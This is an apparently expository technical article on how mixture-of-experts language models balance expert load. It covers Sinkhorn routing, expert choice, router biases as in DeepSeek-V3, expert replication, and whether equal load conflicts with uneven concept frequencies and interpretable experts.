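*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) studies a modified version of BASE called Sinkhorn-BASE. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts from a table of exponentiated scores with one row per token and one column per expert. It rescales the columns to have equal totals, then the rows, and repeats until both conditions nearly hold. Multiplying column $i$ by a factor $v_i$ changes a token's ranking of experts in the same way as adding $\log v_i$ to the score of expert $i$, so the algorithm in effect finds one adjustment per expert for each batch. In the table above, adding anything between 0.4 and 1.0 to the scores for Expert 2 produces the equal assignment. Common and rare concepts are treated much as they are under BASE. If each token then goes to the expert with its highest adjusted score, the counts are only approximately equal, because the algorithm evens out the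 totals in the table, not the final choices.

### Letting experts choose tokens

*Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* reverses the selection. Each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch by its own column of scores and takes the top $C = kT/N$:

$$\mathcal{T}_i = \text{Top}_C\,(s_{1,i}, \dots, s_{T,i})$$

Every expert receives the same number of tokens by construction, but the number of experts per token varies. Several experts may select the same token, and *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* reports that other tokens commonly get no expert.

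With 1,000 places per expert, an expert for the common concept takes the 1,000 tokens that score highest and leaves the other 1,960, which other experts may or may not pick up. The rare concept does better than under a capacity limit, because an expert that scores the concept's 80 tokens highest will process all of them. That expert must still fill its other 920 places with the next-highest-scoring tokens, however poor the match.

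Expert choice has a serious flaw in models that generate text from left to right. Whether an expert selects a token depends on the tokens it competes with, including later ones, so during training the selection reveals something about the text the model is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated that each layer can leak more than

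$$k \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R} \quad \text{bits per token}, \qquad R = \frac{k}{N}$$

With nine layers and an average of 2 out of 16 experts per token, the choice of experts comes to about 50 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

They also found signs of leakage in practice. When experts selected tokens within short 512-token chunks, the training loss was abnormally low, by about 10%, and shuffling tokens between chunks reduced the effect. Expert choice is a more natural fit for diffusion language models because they don't generate strictly from left to right.

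### How a router bias works

Wang and colleagues' router bias also adjusts scores by one number per expert. These adjustments carry over from batch to batch and change a little at a time, rather than being solved for in each batch. All biases start at zero, and each training step proceeds as follows.

1. The router computes a score $s_{t,i}$ for each token and expert. In the main experiments it applies a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
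2. The layer selects the $k$ experts with the highest values of $s_{t,i} + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the bias of expert $i$.
3. The layer weights the outputs of the selected experts by the original scores $s_{t,i}$, without the biases.
4. After the batch, the training program counts the tokens $n_i$ that each expert received and compares them with the average $\bar n$. It then updates each bias by a fixed step $u$:

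$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar n - n_i)$$

Experts that received more tokens than average become slightly harder to select, and those that received fewer become slightly easier to select. This adjustment uses loads from a completed batch, so no information about later tokens leaks into the current selection.

Suppose a token scores 0.70 for Expert 1 and 0.62 for Expert 2, only one expert runs, and $u$ is 0.001. If Expert 1 stays above the average load and Expert 2 stays below it, their adjusted scores after 41 batches are 0.659 and 0.661, so the token now goes to Expert 2. Expert 2's output is still weighted by 0.62, its score without the bias.

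The update rule sets the biases, and the biases don't enter the output weights, so balancing contributes no gradient to the model. The router then learns only through the weights of the selected experts, as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains. A balancing loss, by contrast, adds a contribution from every token's vector to every row of the router.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that router rows were nearly three times as similar to one another in a model trained with the Switch loss as in one balanced only by biases. The Switch-loss model also had a z-loss, which penalizes large router scores, so the balancing loss may not account for the whole difference.

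Even without a balancing gradient, balancing can affect what experts learn, because the bias changes which tokens each expert receives and therefore learns from.

### A bias still aims at uniform load

The update rule leaves the biases unchanged only when every expert has exactly the average load. An expert's bias keeps falling as long as its load is above average, however useful the expert is. This makes the rule stricter than a balancing loss, which only penalizes uneven use. Since sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, a large enough difference in bias outweighs any difference in scores.

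Wang and colleagues measured how close the rule came to its target using maximal violation, which is the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average. Each layer of their models had two shared experts, which process every token, and 64 other experts, of which 6 were selected per token.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Method | Perplexity | Maximal violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
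| 1 billion | 100 billion | Balancing loss | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | Router bias | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion | 200 billion | Balancing loss | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | 200 billion | Router bias | 7.92 | 0.04 |

The busiest expert in the smaller model received 72% more tokens than average with the balancing loss and 4% more with the bias. Perplexity was about 0.6% lower with the bias in both model sizes. With softmax scores, the difference almost disappeared, at 9.599 with the bias and 9.604 with the loss. The loss balanced expert use within each sequence, while the bias balanced it across whole batches, so the comparison doesn't show that the bias alone caused the improvement.

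The step size for updating the biases mattered more than the update rule. With a step of 0.0001, the biases adapted too slowly early in training, and with 0.01 they fluctuated too much later. Changing each bias in proportion to the load error gave slightly more even loads than the fixed step but did not improve perplexity.

Over the long run, router biases affect concepts much as forced assignment does. If a concept covers 37% of tokens and starts out in one of eight experts, that expert's bias falls until most of the concept's tokens go elsewhere, starting with tokens that score almost as high for another expert. If an expert starts with only a rare concept, its bias rises until it receives enough other tokens to make up an equal share. Unlike BASE, biases allow uneven use within a single batch. A batch with an unusual amount of Spanish can send extra tokens to a Spanish expert while barely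 changing the biases.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese lab DeepSeek-AI, where several of Wang's coauthors worked, soon adopted the method on a much larger scale. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token, that was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For each token, each layer runs 8 of its 256 routed experts, plus a shared expert. The model balances load mainly through a router bias and drops no tokens.

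DeepSeek-V3 also has a balancing loss on each sequence, with a very small weight of 0.0001. Its router bias evens out the load over whole batches, but most of a single sequence's tokens can still go to a few experts. The loss guards against extreme cases of this. As Li points out, it is therefore inaccurate to say that DeepSeek-V3 has no balancing loss.

To compare specialization, DeepSeek-AI trained two models of about 16 billion parameters, one with a balancing loss and one with biases. It recorded their expert loads on Wikipedia, computer code, mathematics and other parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. Loads varied more across domains in the model with biases, which DeepSeek-AI interprets as greater specialization.

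This result shows that experts specialize more by domain, but not that they align with concepts. DeepSeek-AI attributes the difference to the scope of balancing, since a loss on every sequence pushes the router to use experts evenly even within a page of mathematics, while a batch-wide bias does not. The comparison supports relaxing balance within sequences, but does not show whether uniform load over the whole corpus still forces different concepts to share experts.

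### Equal token counts can hide unequal weight

Router biases and maximal violation both depend only on token counts. In a study of the router z-loss, Li, Jin and colleagues warn that these counts can look balanced when experts contribute very unequally to the output. They propose applying the maximal violation formula to the sum of each expert's output weights instead. Their experiments used models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer.

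For example, two experts might each receive 1,000 tokens, one with an average weight of 0.50 and the other with 0.05. The violation by count is zero. The sums of the weights are 500 and 50, with a mean of 275, so the violation by weight is $(500-275)/275 = 0.82$. Shazeer and colleagues penalized imbalance in both load (token count) and importance (summed weight) because the two can differ. A bias corrects only load, and it can widen the gap between load and importance, because it sends an expert tokens with low original scores and still uses those scores as the weights.

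Li and colleagues describe a related failure, mostly in early layers, in which the router barely distinguishes the selected experts from those ranked just below them. Every expert gets its fair share of tokens, but several respond to similar tokens and do redundant work. Such an expert would be a poor candidate for concept alignment even though its load looks normal.

The z-loss itself penalizes large scores. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) gives the formula, in which $\theta_{t,i}$ is the router's score before the sigmoid:

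$$\mathcal{L}_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\theta_{t,i}}\Big)^2$$

The z-loss is meant to prevent numerical problems, but Li and colleagues argue that many developers mistake it for a balancing tool. In their experiments, giving it a large weight helped the first layers but made experts in the last layer collapse.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* gives the z-loss a small weight of 0.0001 and describes it as purely a numerical guard that doesn't interfere with the biases. That claim may be too strong. In a layer with many experts, the z-loss pushes scores down before the sigmoid, and the sigmoid compresses differences between very low scores. Scores of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.50, while −3 and −4 become 0.05 and 0.02. A bias difference of 0.05 in favor of the lower-scoring expert changes which expert is chosen in the second case but not in the first.

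### Copying and moving busy experts

Hardware needs equal work on each processor, which is a weaker requirement than equal work for each expert. Suppose that eight experts receive 37%, 15%, 13%, 12%, 10%, 6%, 4% and 3% of the tokens, and that the system has four processors. If each expert exists only once, some processor must handle at least 37%. With a second copy of the busiest expert, the operator can place the experts like this:

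| Processor | Experts, by share of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of the 37% expert, 6% | 24.5% |
| 2 | Half of the 37% expert, 4%, 3% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 15%, 10% | 25% |
| 4 | 13%, 12% | 25% |

The processors are now almost perfectly balanced, and every token still goes to the expert that the router selected, so neither the common concept nor the rare ones have to move to a different expert. The two copies have identical parameters, so the model's outputs don't change.

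DeepSeek-AI used this method to run DeepSeek-V3. When the model processes prompts, each of 32 processors holds 8 of a layer's 256 experts and an extra copy of one busy expert. The system uses recent traffic to choose which experts to copy and updates the choice about every ten minutes. *FreeBalance* (2026) predicts a layer's load before tokens reach it, so the system can rearrange experts without delaying the tokens. This reduced the ratio of the busiest processor's load to the average by up to 32.8% and the time to process a prompt by 13.1%, without changing routing decisions or outputs.

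Copies take up memory, and moving experts takes time. During training, copies of an expert also have to stay identical as its parameters change. Placement does not prevent routing collapse, because it does not change the router's choices. Li considers it an open question how much of load balancing can move from training to this kind of runtime management.

The routing itself can also enforce the weaker requirement. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) assigns experts to groups that match processors and selects a fixed number from each group for each token. This keeps the load even across processors, and in principle lets one expert in a group be much busier than another. But it constrains the router, since a token can't use two experts from the same group if the rule allows only one. The design also keeps an ordinary balancing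 loss over all individual experts, so their loads are less free to differ than grouping alone would allow.

### What current models use

Technical reports from 2026 show that the DeepSeek-V3 recipe has spread, with small variations. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters, selects 6 of 384 experts per token and has one shared expert. Both models use a router bias with a step of 0.001 and a sequence-level loss with a weight of 0.0001.

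*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines a bias with a sequence-level loss five times as strong, to keep experts balanced on data unlike the pretraining data. It adds a z-loss with a weight of 0.00001. The bias step stays at 0.001 during warm-up and then gradually shrinks to zero, so the biases hardly change near the end of training. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* also uses a bias and no batch-level balancing loss, and gives its sequence-level loss a weight of 0.001.

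Some recent open-weight models still use a balancing loss instead of router biases. Qwen3, from 2025, measures this loss over the global batch, according to Li, who counts both approaches as part of the current mainstream. Li also lists dropless software and runtime placement as standard components, so capacity limits have lost much of their importance. Uniform load remains the target during training, whether a model uses a loss or biases.

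The first three expert layers of each DeepSeek-V4 model are an exception. They use hash routing, in which a fixed function of the token's identity determines its experts. The token "bank" goes to the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about loans, and no bias or loss can change this assignment. Each expert in these layers receives a fixed list of tokens, but nothing makes the hash function put related words on the same list.

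## Why equal load conflicts with uneven concept frequencies

Equal load conflicts more seriously with having one concept per expert when concept frequencies differ more. Evidence of how much they differ comes from word counts and from how often sparse autoencoder features are active.

### How uneven concepts are

In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. A more flexible version, for the item of rank $i$, is

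$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+q)^a}$$

where $a$ sets how quickly frequencies fall and the offset $q$ flattens the top of the ranking. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, gives $a = 1$ and $q = 2.7$ for written English. The most common word is then about 28 times as frequent as the hundredth and 270 times as frequent as the thousandth.

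Words are only a rough stand-in for concepts, so Ayonrinde also fitted the curve to the feature frequencies of published sparse autoencoders, and the fit was close ($R^2 = 0.98$). For a small model, GPT-2, $a$ was again about 1 and $q$ was 6.8, which makes the most common feature about 14 times as frequent as the hundredth and 130 times as frequent as the thousandth. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 for three autoencoders of different sizes, though only in the middle of the ranking. The rarest features were rarer than a power law predicts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses a different curve, in which the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell shape. The curves differ in detail, but in all of them the frequencies span several orders of magnitude.

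A few features also account for a disproportionate share of the activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. The ten most frequent features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. If all features contributed equally, ten out of 4,000 would supply 0.25%.

Feature counts are an imperfect measure of concept frequency. Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most activation tended to be harder to interpret, so some very common features may be mixtures of concepts. An autoencoder can also split one common concept into many features, which makes concept frequencies look more even than they are. Developers also influence the frequencies. *Llama Scope* (2024) aimed for fewer than 2% of features to be active on more than a tenth of tokens, and considered it satisfactory for about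 10% of features to be inactive over 100,000 tokens. Some of the unevenness may also come from training. Ayonrinde speculates that features active early receive more gradient, improve, and become active more often, much like the feedback loop behind routing collapse. Word counts don't have these problems, and they show a similar spread. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, uses Zipf-like frequencies by default, but it assumes them based on earlier work and adds no new evidence.

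Ayonrinde also tested equal feature use by having each feature select the same number of tokens from the batch, as in expert choice. Equal use did worse than Zipf-like use by more than 10% on a measure of how much of the model's performance the autoencoder preserves, even though a choice among equally likely options carries the most information. With eight options, equal use gives 3 bits per choice, compared with 2.6 bits if use is proportional to one over rank. The result is the closest direct evidence that equal use fits natural concepts badly, but it probably exaggerates the harm to experts, which tolerate mixing better than single features do.

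### Splitting and merging

Yang (2025) argues in *Latent Prototype Routing* that token vectors form clusters of very different sizes, so strictly uniform load reduces "semantic purity and diversity".

Suppose that each token has exactly one concept and that concept $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of all tokens. Equal load gives each of the $N$ experts a load of $k/N$. An expert that receives only tokens of concept $j$ cannot have a load above $p_j$. It can therefore reach its required load only if $p_j$ is at least $k/N$. To be concept-aligned, it must also receive more than half of the concept's tokens, so $k/N$ must be greater than $p_j/2$. Together, these conditions give

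$$\frac{k}{N} \le p_j < \frac{2k}{N}$$

A concept with a frequency below this range can't fill an expert, so any expert that handles it must also handle something else. A concept with a frequency above the range must be split among so many experts that none receives most of it.

Take eight concepts with frequencies proportional to one over rank, and eight experts with top-1 routing. Each expert must receive 12.5% of tokens.

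| Concept | Share of tokens | Experts it would fill at equal load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 2.94 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 1.47 |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 9.2% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 0.59 |
| 6 | 6.1% | 0.49 |
| 7 | 5.3% | 0.42 |
| 8 | 4.6% | 0.37 |

The first three concepts need 2.9, 1.5 and 1.0 experts, which leaves 2.6 experts for the other five concepts. Only Concept 2 can have an exactly aligned expert, because only its frequency is between 12.5% and 25%. That expert would receive 68% of the concept's tokens. Concept 3 is slightly too rare to fill an expert, so an expert assigned to it would have to take about 2% of its load from other concepts.

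At most three of the eight experts can be unmixed, two holding parts of Concept 1 and one holding part of Concept 2. The following arrangement has equal loads and relatively little mixing.

| Expert | What its tokens consist of |
|---|---|
| 1 | Concept 1 |
| 2 | Concept 1 |
| 3 | 94% Concept 1, 6% Concept 8 |
| 4 | Concept 2 |
| 5 | 49% Concept 6, 47% Concept 2, 3% Concept 8, 1% Concept 7 |
| 6 | 98% Concept 3, 2% Concept 8 |
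| 7 | 59% Concept 5, 41% Concept 7 |
| 8 | 74% Concept 4, 26% Concept 8 |

Equal load mainly harms the rarer concepts. Concept 1 is spread over three experts, but each of those experts is still easy to name. None of Concepts 4 to 8 has an expert to itself, and the tokens of Concept 8 are split among four experts. The experts can all still be distinct from one another under equal load.

### What one concept per expert costs

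Forced assignment and a router bias require this splitting and merging, whereas a balancing loss only adds a penalty for avoiding it. If each of the eight experts holds one whole concept, the squared shares add up to 0.207. The effective number of experts is then $1/0.207 = 4.8$, and the Switch loss is $8 \times 0.207 = 1.65$, compared with 1 for equal use. At the usual weight of 0.01, the difference adds $0.01 \times 0.65 = 0.0065$ to the training loss.

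Having one concept per expert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the prediction loss by more than 0.0065 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Using the effective penalty instead cuts this threshold by about half. For comparison, perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in the 2024 router-bias experiments, which is a loss reduction of 0.0063 nats per token.

The price for a single token can be worked out in the same way. Moving a small share of tokens from a busy expert to a less busy one lowers the effective penalty by

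$$\alpha N (f_{\text{busy}} - f_{\text{less busy}})$$

for each token moved. Between the experts for Concepts 1 and 8, this is $0.01 \times 8 \times (0.368 - 0.046) = 0.026$ nats. A token of Concept 1 should stay with its own expert if the other expert would predict it worse by more than that. If the two concepts have little in common, the difference in prediction could easily be larger. That is another reason to expect a weak balancing loss to move mainly borderline tokens.

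The result depends heavily on the number of experts and the shape of the frequency curve. The table below assumes one expert per concept and a weight of 0.01. The rows with an offset use 6.8, the value Ayonrinde fitted to autoencoder features.

| Experts and concepts | Frequency proportional to | Effective number of experts | Switch loss | Extra cost | Price of keeping a token in the busiest expert instead of the least busy |
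|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/rank | 4.8 | 1.65 | 0.0065 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 1/(rank + 6.8) | 7.7 | 1.05 | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| 128 | 1/rank | 18 | 7.10 | 0.061 | 0.23 |
| 128 | 1/(rank + 6.8) | 66 | 1.94 | 0.009 | 0.053 |

With eight concepts and the offset, the conflict nearly disappears because the most common features differ in frequency by less than a factor of two. The conflict returns with 128 concepts, and under the plain 1/rank curve the extra balancing loss from aligned experts is roughly ten times what it is with eight. A balancing-loss weight that is harmless in a model with a few large experts can therefore put far more pressure against alignment in a model with many small ones.

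Yang's own experiments are consistent with equal use hurting performance, but they don't isolate its effect. Yang trained 0.6-billion-parameter versions of three well-known architectures, each with 8 of 128 experts active. A new router reduced the Gini coefficient of the loads (0 for equal use, close to 1 for extreme concentration) from 0.64–0.79 to around 0.05. The test loss rose slightly in all three cases, by 0.02 to 0.06. But the new router also compressed each token's vector to 16 dimensions and added several other loss terms, any of which could have raised the loss. Yang also trained the models on only a billion tokens.

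### Smaller experts

Using more, smaller experts can let a rare concept fill one, but only if $k/N$, the share of tokens each expert receives under equal load, falls. Developers often split each expert into several smaller ones and run proportionally more of them to keep the computation per token constant, which leaves $k/N$ unchanged. For example, replacing 8 experts and top-1 routing with 64 experts and top-8 routing keeps the equal load at 12.5%, so concepts 3 to 8 still can't fill an expert.

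| Model | Active experts | Equal load | Share of an expert that a concept with 0.1% of tokens would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 (larger model) | 6 of 384 | 1.6% | 6.4% |

The share of tokens each expert receives is falling in large models, but a concept must still account for 1 in 64 tokens to fill an expert in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Most concepts a person could name are much rarer.

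Inside the experts, a low $k/N$ does seem to go with neurons that detect single concepts more accurately. Herbst and colleagues tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, in 12 models. The best neurons in mixture-of-experts models did better than the best in dense models. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Total size doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since OLMoE also beat a dense model from the same family that has a similar total number of parameters but uses seven times as many per token.

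The method may favor models with many experts, though. Herbst and colleagues took the best result over all layers and experts, so a model with more experts had more chances at a good result. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, which may be an easier set. Most importantly, clean neurons make an expert easier to analyze, but Lasy and colleagues objected that such an expert can still receive unrelated inputs.

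### Several experts per token

The arithmetic so far has assumed that each token has one concept, but a real token can be Spanish, a verb and part of a recipe at once. With several experts per token, the router could send it to one expert for Spanish, one for verbs and one for cooking. The shares of overlapping concepts can add up to more than 100%, so more of them can be common enough to fill an expert. Without overlap, at most $N/k$ concepts can reach the threshold of $k/N$ (8 concepts in gpt-oss-20b), but with enough overlap, every expert in the layer could in principle hold a single concept.

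Routing each token to $k$ experts helps with broad properties that many tokens share. It doesn't help a rare concept fill an expert, because an expert receives each token at most once, however many other experts also receive it. Raising $k$ without adding experts increases how frequent a concept must be to fill one.

A rare concept could instead correspond to a combination of experts. There are 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts out of 64, far more than enough for any list of concepts. To find the concept, researchers would then have to label combinations, losing the main advantage of using experts as units, which is that there are few of them.

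### Splitting a concept into meaningful parts

Splitting a common concept does less harm if each part is also a recognizable concept. Bricken and colleagues observed similar splits in sparse autoencoders, where a feature in a small autoencoder often corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one. If Concept 1 in the example were computer code, one expert could handle Python, another web languages, and a third all other code. Merged concepts can also form a recognizable category. Concepts 5 and 7 together make up 12.6% of tokens, almost exactly one expert's load. If they were French and Italian, their shared expert could specialize in Romance languages.

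Equal load conflicts with assigning one expert to each concept on a fixed list, because some concepts are much more frequent than others. It may still be compatible with nameable experts if the concepts in real text can be divided into natural groups that occur about equally often. But the parts of a common concept probably differ in frequency too, so dividing concepts along natural boundaries will seldom produce equal loads.

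The balancing loss doesn't favor natural groups of concepts over arbitrary ones, but the prediction loss and the router's tendency to send similar vectors to the same expert might. They could well group French with Italian, for example. They help less with concepts that don't resemble any others, or whose most similar concepts already fill their experts.

### Too few experts, or loads that are too even

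The example had as many experts as concepts, so equal load caused all of the mixing. Real layers have far fewer experts than there are concepts, so most experts would be mixed even without any balancing. Finding a mixed expert in a trained model therefore doesn't show that balancing caused the mixing.

Suppose there are 1,000 concepts whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank, and each token goes to one of $N$ experts. If loads can differ, all but one of the experts can each take one whole concept, and the last expert takes the rest. If loads must be equal, only concepts that make up between $1/N$ and $2/N$ of tokens can have an aligned expert.

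| Experts | Concepts that could have an aligned expert with free loads | With equal loads |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 128 | 127 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 67 |

With eight experts, at least 992 of the 1,000 concepts have no aligned expert, with or without load balancing, so the shortage of experts is the main problem. With 1,000 experts there is no shortage, but equal load alone prevents 933 concepts from having an aligned expert. Adding experts therefore increases the number of aligned experts but also makes balancing a more important cause of mixing.

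The column for free loads gives a best case, since it shows only what is possible. With eight experts, the leftover expert would receive 65% of all tokens, leaving the other seven badly underused. Even without balancing, a model would benefit from dividing that load, and it might also benefit from splitting common concepts.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) works out how much splitting is efficient, for the features of sparse autoencoders. Suppose that giving $n_i$ units to concept $i$ reduces the loss on that concept in proportion to $n_i^{-\beta}$. The best way to divide a fixed number of units minimizes $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more unit must help every concept equally, so $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be the same for all of them. This gives

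$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Equal load with no mixing would require $n_i \propto p_i$. The efficient division also gives more experts to common concepts, but the number rises less steeply with frequency. With $\beta = 1$, the eight concepts in the example should get 1.8, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 experts, whereas equal load gives them from 2.9 for the most common to 0.4 for the least common.

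By this calculation, about half of the extra experts that equal load gives to Concept 1 would be worth having even without balancing. The calculation treats an expert like an autoencoder feature and uses an illustrative $\beta$, so the exact share means little. But it shows that split concepts, like mixed experts, are not by themselves evidence of harm from balancing. The same work finds that when frequencies fall steeply, extra units accumulate on common concepts while rare ones remain uncovered for longer. With $a = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, sixteen times as many units cover only eight times as many concepts.

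### An experiment with known clusters

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in natural text, so a clean test needs artificial data. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, generated points from six well-separated clusters, each with its own linear rule for predicting an output. They then fitted 16 experts to 10,000 points. They compared training without balancing to training with a penalty on uneven use,

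$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\rho_i \log(N \bar\rho_i)$$

where $\bar\rho_i$ is expert $i$'s average routing share and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero when all shares are equal. In one version of the data, the six clusters were equally common. In the other, their shares were 38.9%, 25.7%, 16.9%, 11.2%, 7.4% and 0.0001%. Each setting had 20 runs with different random seeds.

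Without the penalty, the models used about as many experts as clusters. The effective number of experts was 6.09 for equal clusters and 3.82 for skewed clusters, compared with 6 and 3.79 if each cluster had its own expert. The routing shares therefore reflected the uneven frequencies of the data, although the models were not given the number of clusters in training.

Without the penalty, 100% of runs succeeded on equal clusters and 85% on skewed ones, where success meant that the fitted distribution ended up very close to the true one on new data. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the effective numbers rose to about 7.0 and 5.4, and the success rate stayed the same. Stronger penalties raised the effective numbers further but reduced the success rate, which was 25% to 45% at $\lambda = 0.4$ and above.

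The penalty also made the models harder to shrink. Candocia and colleagues removed all but the experts with the largest weights, without retraining. Models trained without the penalty were as accurate with about six experts as with all 16, but strongly balanced models needed nearly all of their experts because balancing had spread each cluster over several.

The fall in success doesn't reflect an unavoidable trade-off. With equal clusters, a model could assign three identical experts to each of four clusters and two to each of the remaining clusters. This arrangement would fit the data perfectly with nearly equal loads, and the penalty would be at most 0.02 even at $\lambda = 1$. A similar arrangement exists for the skewed clusters. The strongly balanced runs did not reach such solutions within the 10,000 updates allowed, so the penalty seems to have made training harder without ruling out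 a good result. Candocia and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to the training budget they tested.

The penalty was also strong by the standards of language models. When six of 16 experts share the work equally, the weakest penalty in the experiment ($\lambda = 0.1$) is $0.1 \times \ln(16/6) = 0.098$. The Switch loss at its usual weight would penalize the same arrangement by $0.01 \times (16/6 - 1) = 0.017$. The experiment's weakest penalty was therefore almost six times as large, yet it did not measurably reduce success.

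The experiment barely tests rare concepts. The rarest cluster had an expected count of 0.01 among the 10,000 training points, so it was absent from the training data in nearly every run, and a model could succeed without handling it. The next rarest cluster made up 7.4% of the data, which is more than one expert's equal share of 6.3%. Since experts outnumbered clusters, every cluster that appeared in the data could fill at least one expert. The experiment therefore shows how balancing splits concepts, but it hardly tests merging, which does more damage to interpretability.

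The routing was also simpler than in a language model. Every expert contributed to every input in proportion to its probability, with no top-k selection, and each expert was a linear function.

The theory in the same paper shows that, for clusters of this kind, the router's ideal bias for an expert includes the logarithm of its cluster's frequency. In the example with eight concepts, the expert for Concept 1 should therefore get a bias $\ln 8 = 2.08$ higher than the expert for Concept 8, all else being equal. A load-balancing rule moves the biases in the opposite direction. This matters mostly for borderline tokens, because the experts' scores for clear-cut tokens differ by much more.

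The other result is that rare concepts are hard to find even without balancing. The proof starts each expert at a random data point and requires at least one to start in every cluster. With eight experts, the chance that none starts in a concept with 4.6% of the tokens is $0.954^8$, or 69%. The number of experts needed to cover all concepts grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the rarest concept's frequency. Removing the balancing loss would therefore not by itself give every rare concept an expert.

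Balancing can also help when experts are small. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* includes a test on images of handwritten digits with two deliberately narrow experts, neither of which could handle the whole task well. Without balancing, accuracy fell as the loads became more uneven. With balancing, the loads stayed closer to equal and accuracy did not show the same drop. But the ten digits are about equally common in this dataset, so two experts can take five digits each and have equal loads. Uneven concept frequencies prevent this agreement between balancing and the natural division of the data.

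### Superposition inside experts

If an expert must hold several concepts, it matters how cleanly it represents them. Chaudhari and colleagues studied this by adding experts and a router to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which had to compress a list of features into a few dimensions and then recover it. They compared a dense network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to layers that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

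The dense network had the most superposition, and superposition fell as the number of experts rose. Features interfere only with other features in the same expert, so dividing them among experts removes many possible sources of interference. The dense network recovered its inputs more accurately, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. It also stored more features than it had dimensions, while the layers with experts stored roughly one per dimension, so part of the reduction in superposition came from representing fewer features.

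It is unclear whether the models in this comparison were trained with load balancing. The description of the experiment first includes the Switch loss, with a weight of 0.01 to prevent collapse, but a few lines later says that balancing was deliberately left out. A second set of experiments, on how single features switch between representations, did use the loss, yet the list of limitations describes the whole study as having no balancing loss. The results therefore can't support the claim that balancing is harmless to clean representation, or the claim that leaving it out produced the clean representation.

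In a third set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues examined which features an expert represents cleanly, that is, without interference. With random initialization, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no features cleanly. When the researchers initialized each router row with a chosen set of features, the number fell to 335. The features an expert represented cleanly were usually ones the router had sent to it from the start, and they were the features weighted most heavily in the loss. When all features were weighted equally, every expert stored its features in superposition.

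Giving a feature more weight in the loss doesn't make it appear in more inputs. In all of these experiments, every feature was equally likely to be active, so experts could have equal loads without splitting a common feature or merging rare ones. The conflict between equal load and uneven frequencies therefore could not arise.

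## Balancing within each batch or across the whole corpus

The arithmetic of splitting and merging compared each concept's frequency with an expert's load over all tokens. Training programs usually measure load over far fewer tokens, and the set they count is the balancing scope. When the scope is narrow, equal load can conflict with concept alignment even if all concepts are equally common.

Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is fiction, and a layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them. If one expert handled code and the other handled fiction, their loads would be equal over the corpus. But if the balancing loss measures load within a single sequence, a page of code sends every token to the code expert, and the loss pushes code tokens toward the fiction expert. A page of fiction likewise pushes fiction tokens toward the code expert, so both experts drift toward handling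 both kinds of text.

In large training runs, developers divide the data for each training step, called the global batch, among many devices, and each device processes micro-batches of a few sequences. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the common training frameworks computed the balancing loss inside each micro-batch and then averaged the results. The sequences in a micro-batch often come from a single domain, so the loss pushed the router to spread tokens across all experts even when the micro-batch contained only code.

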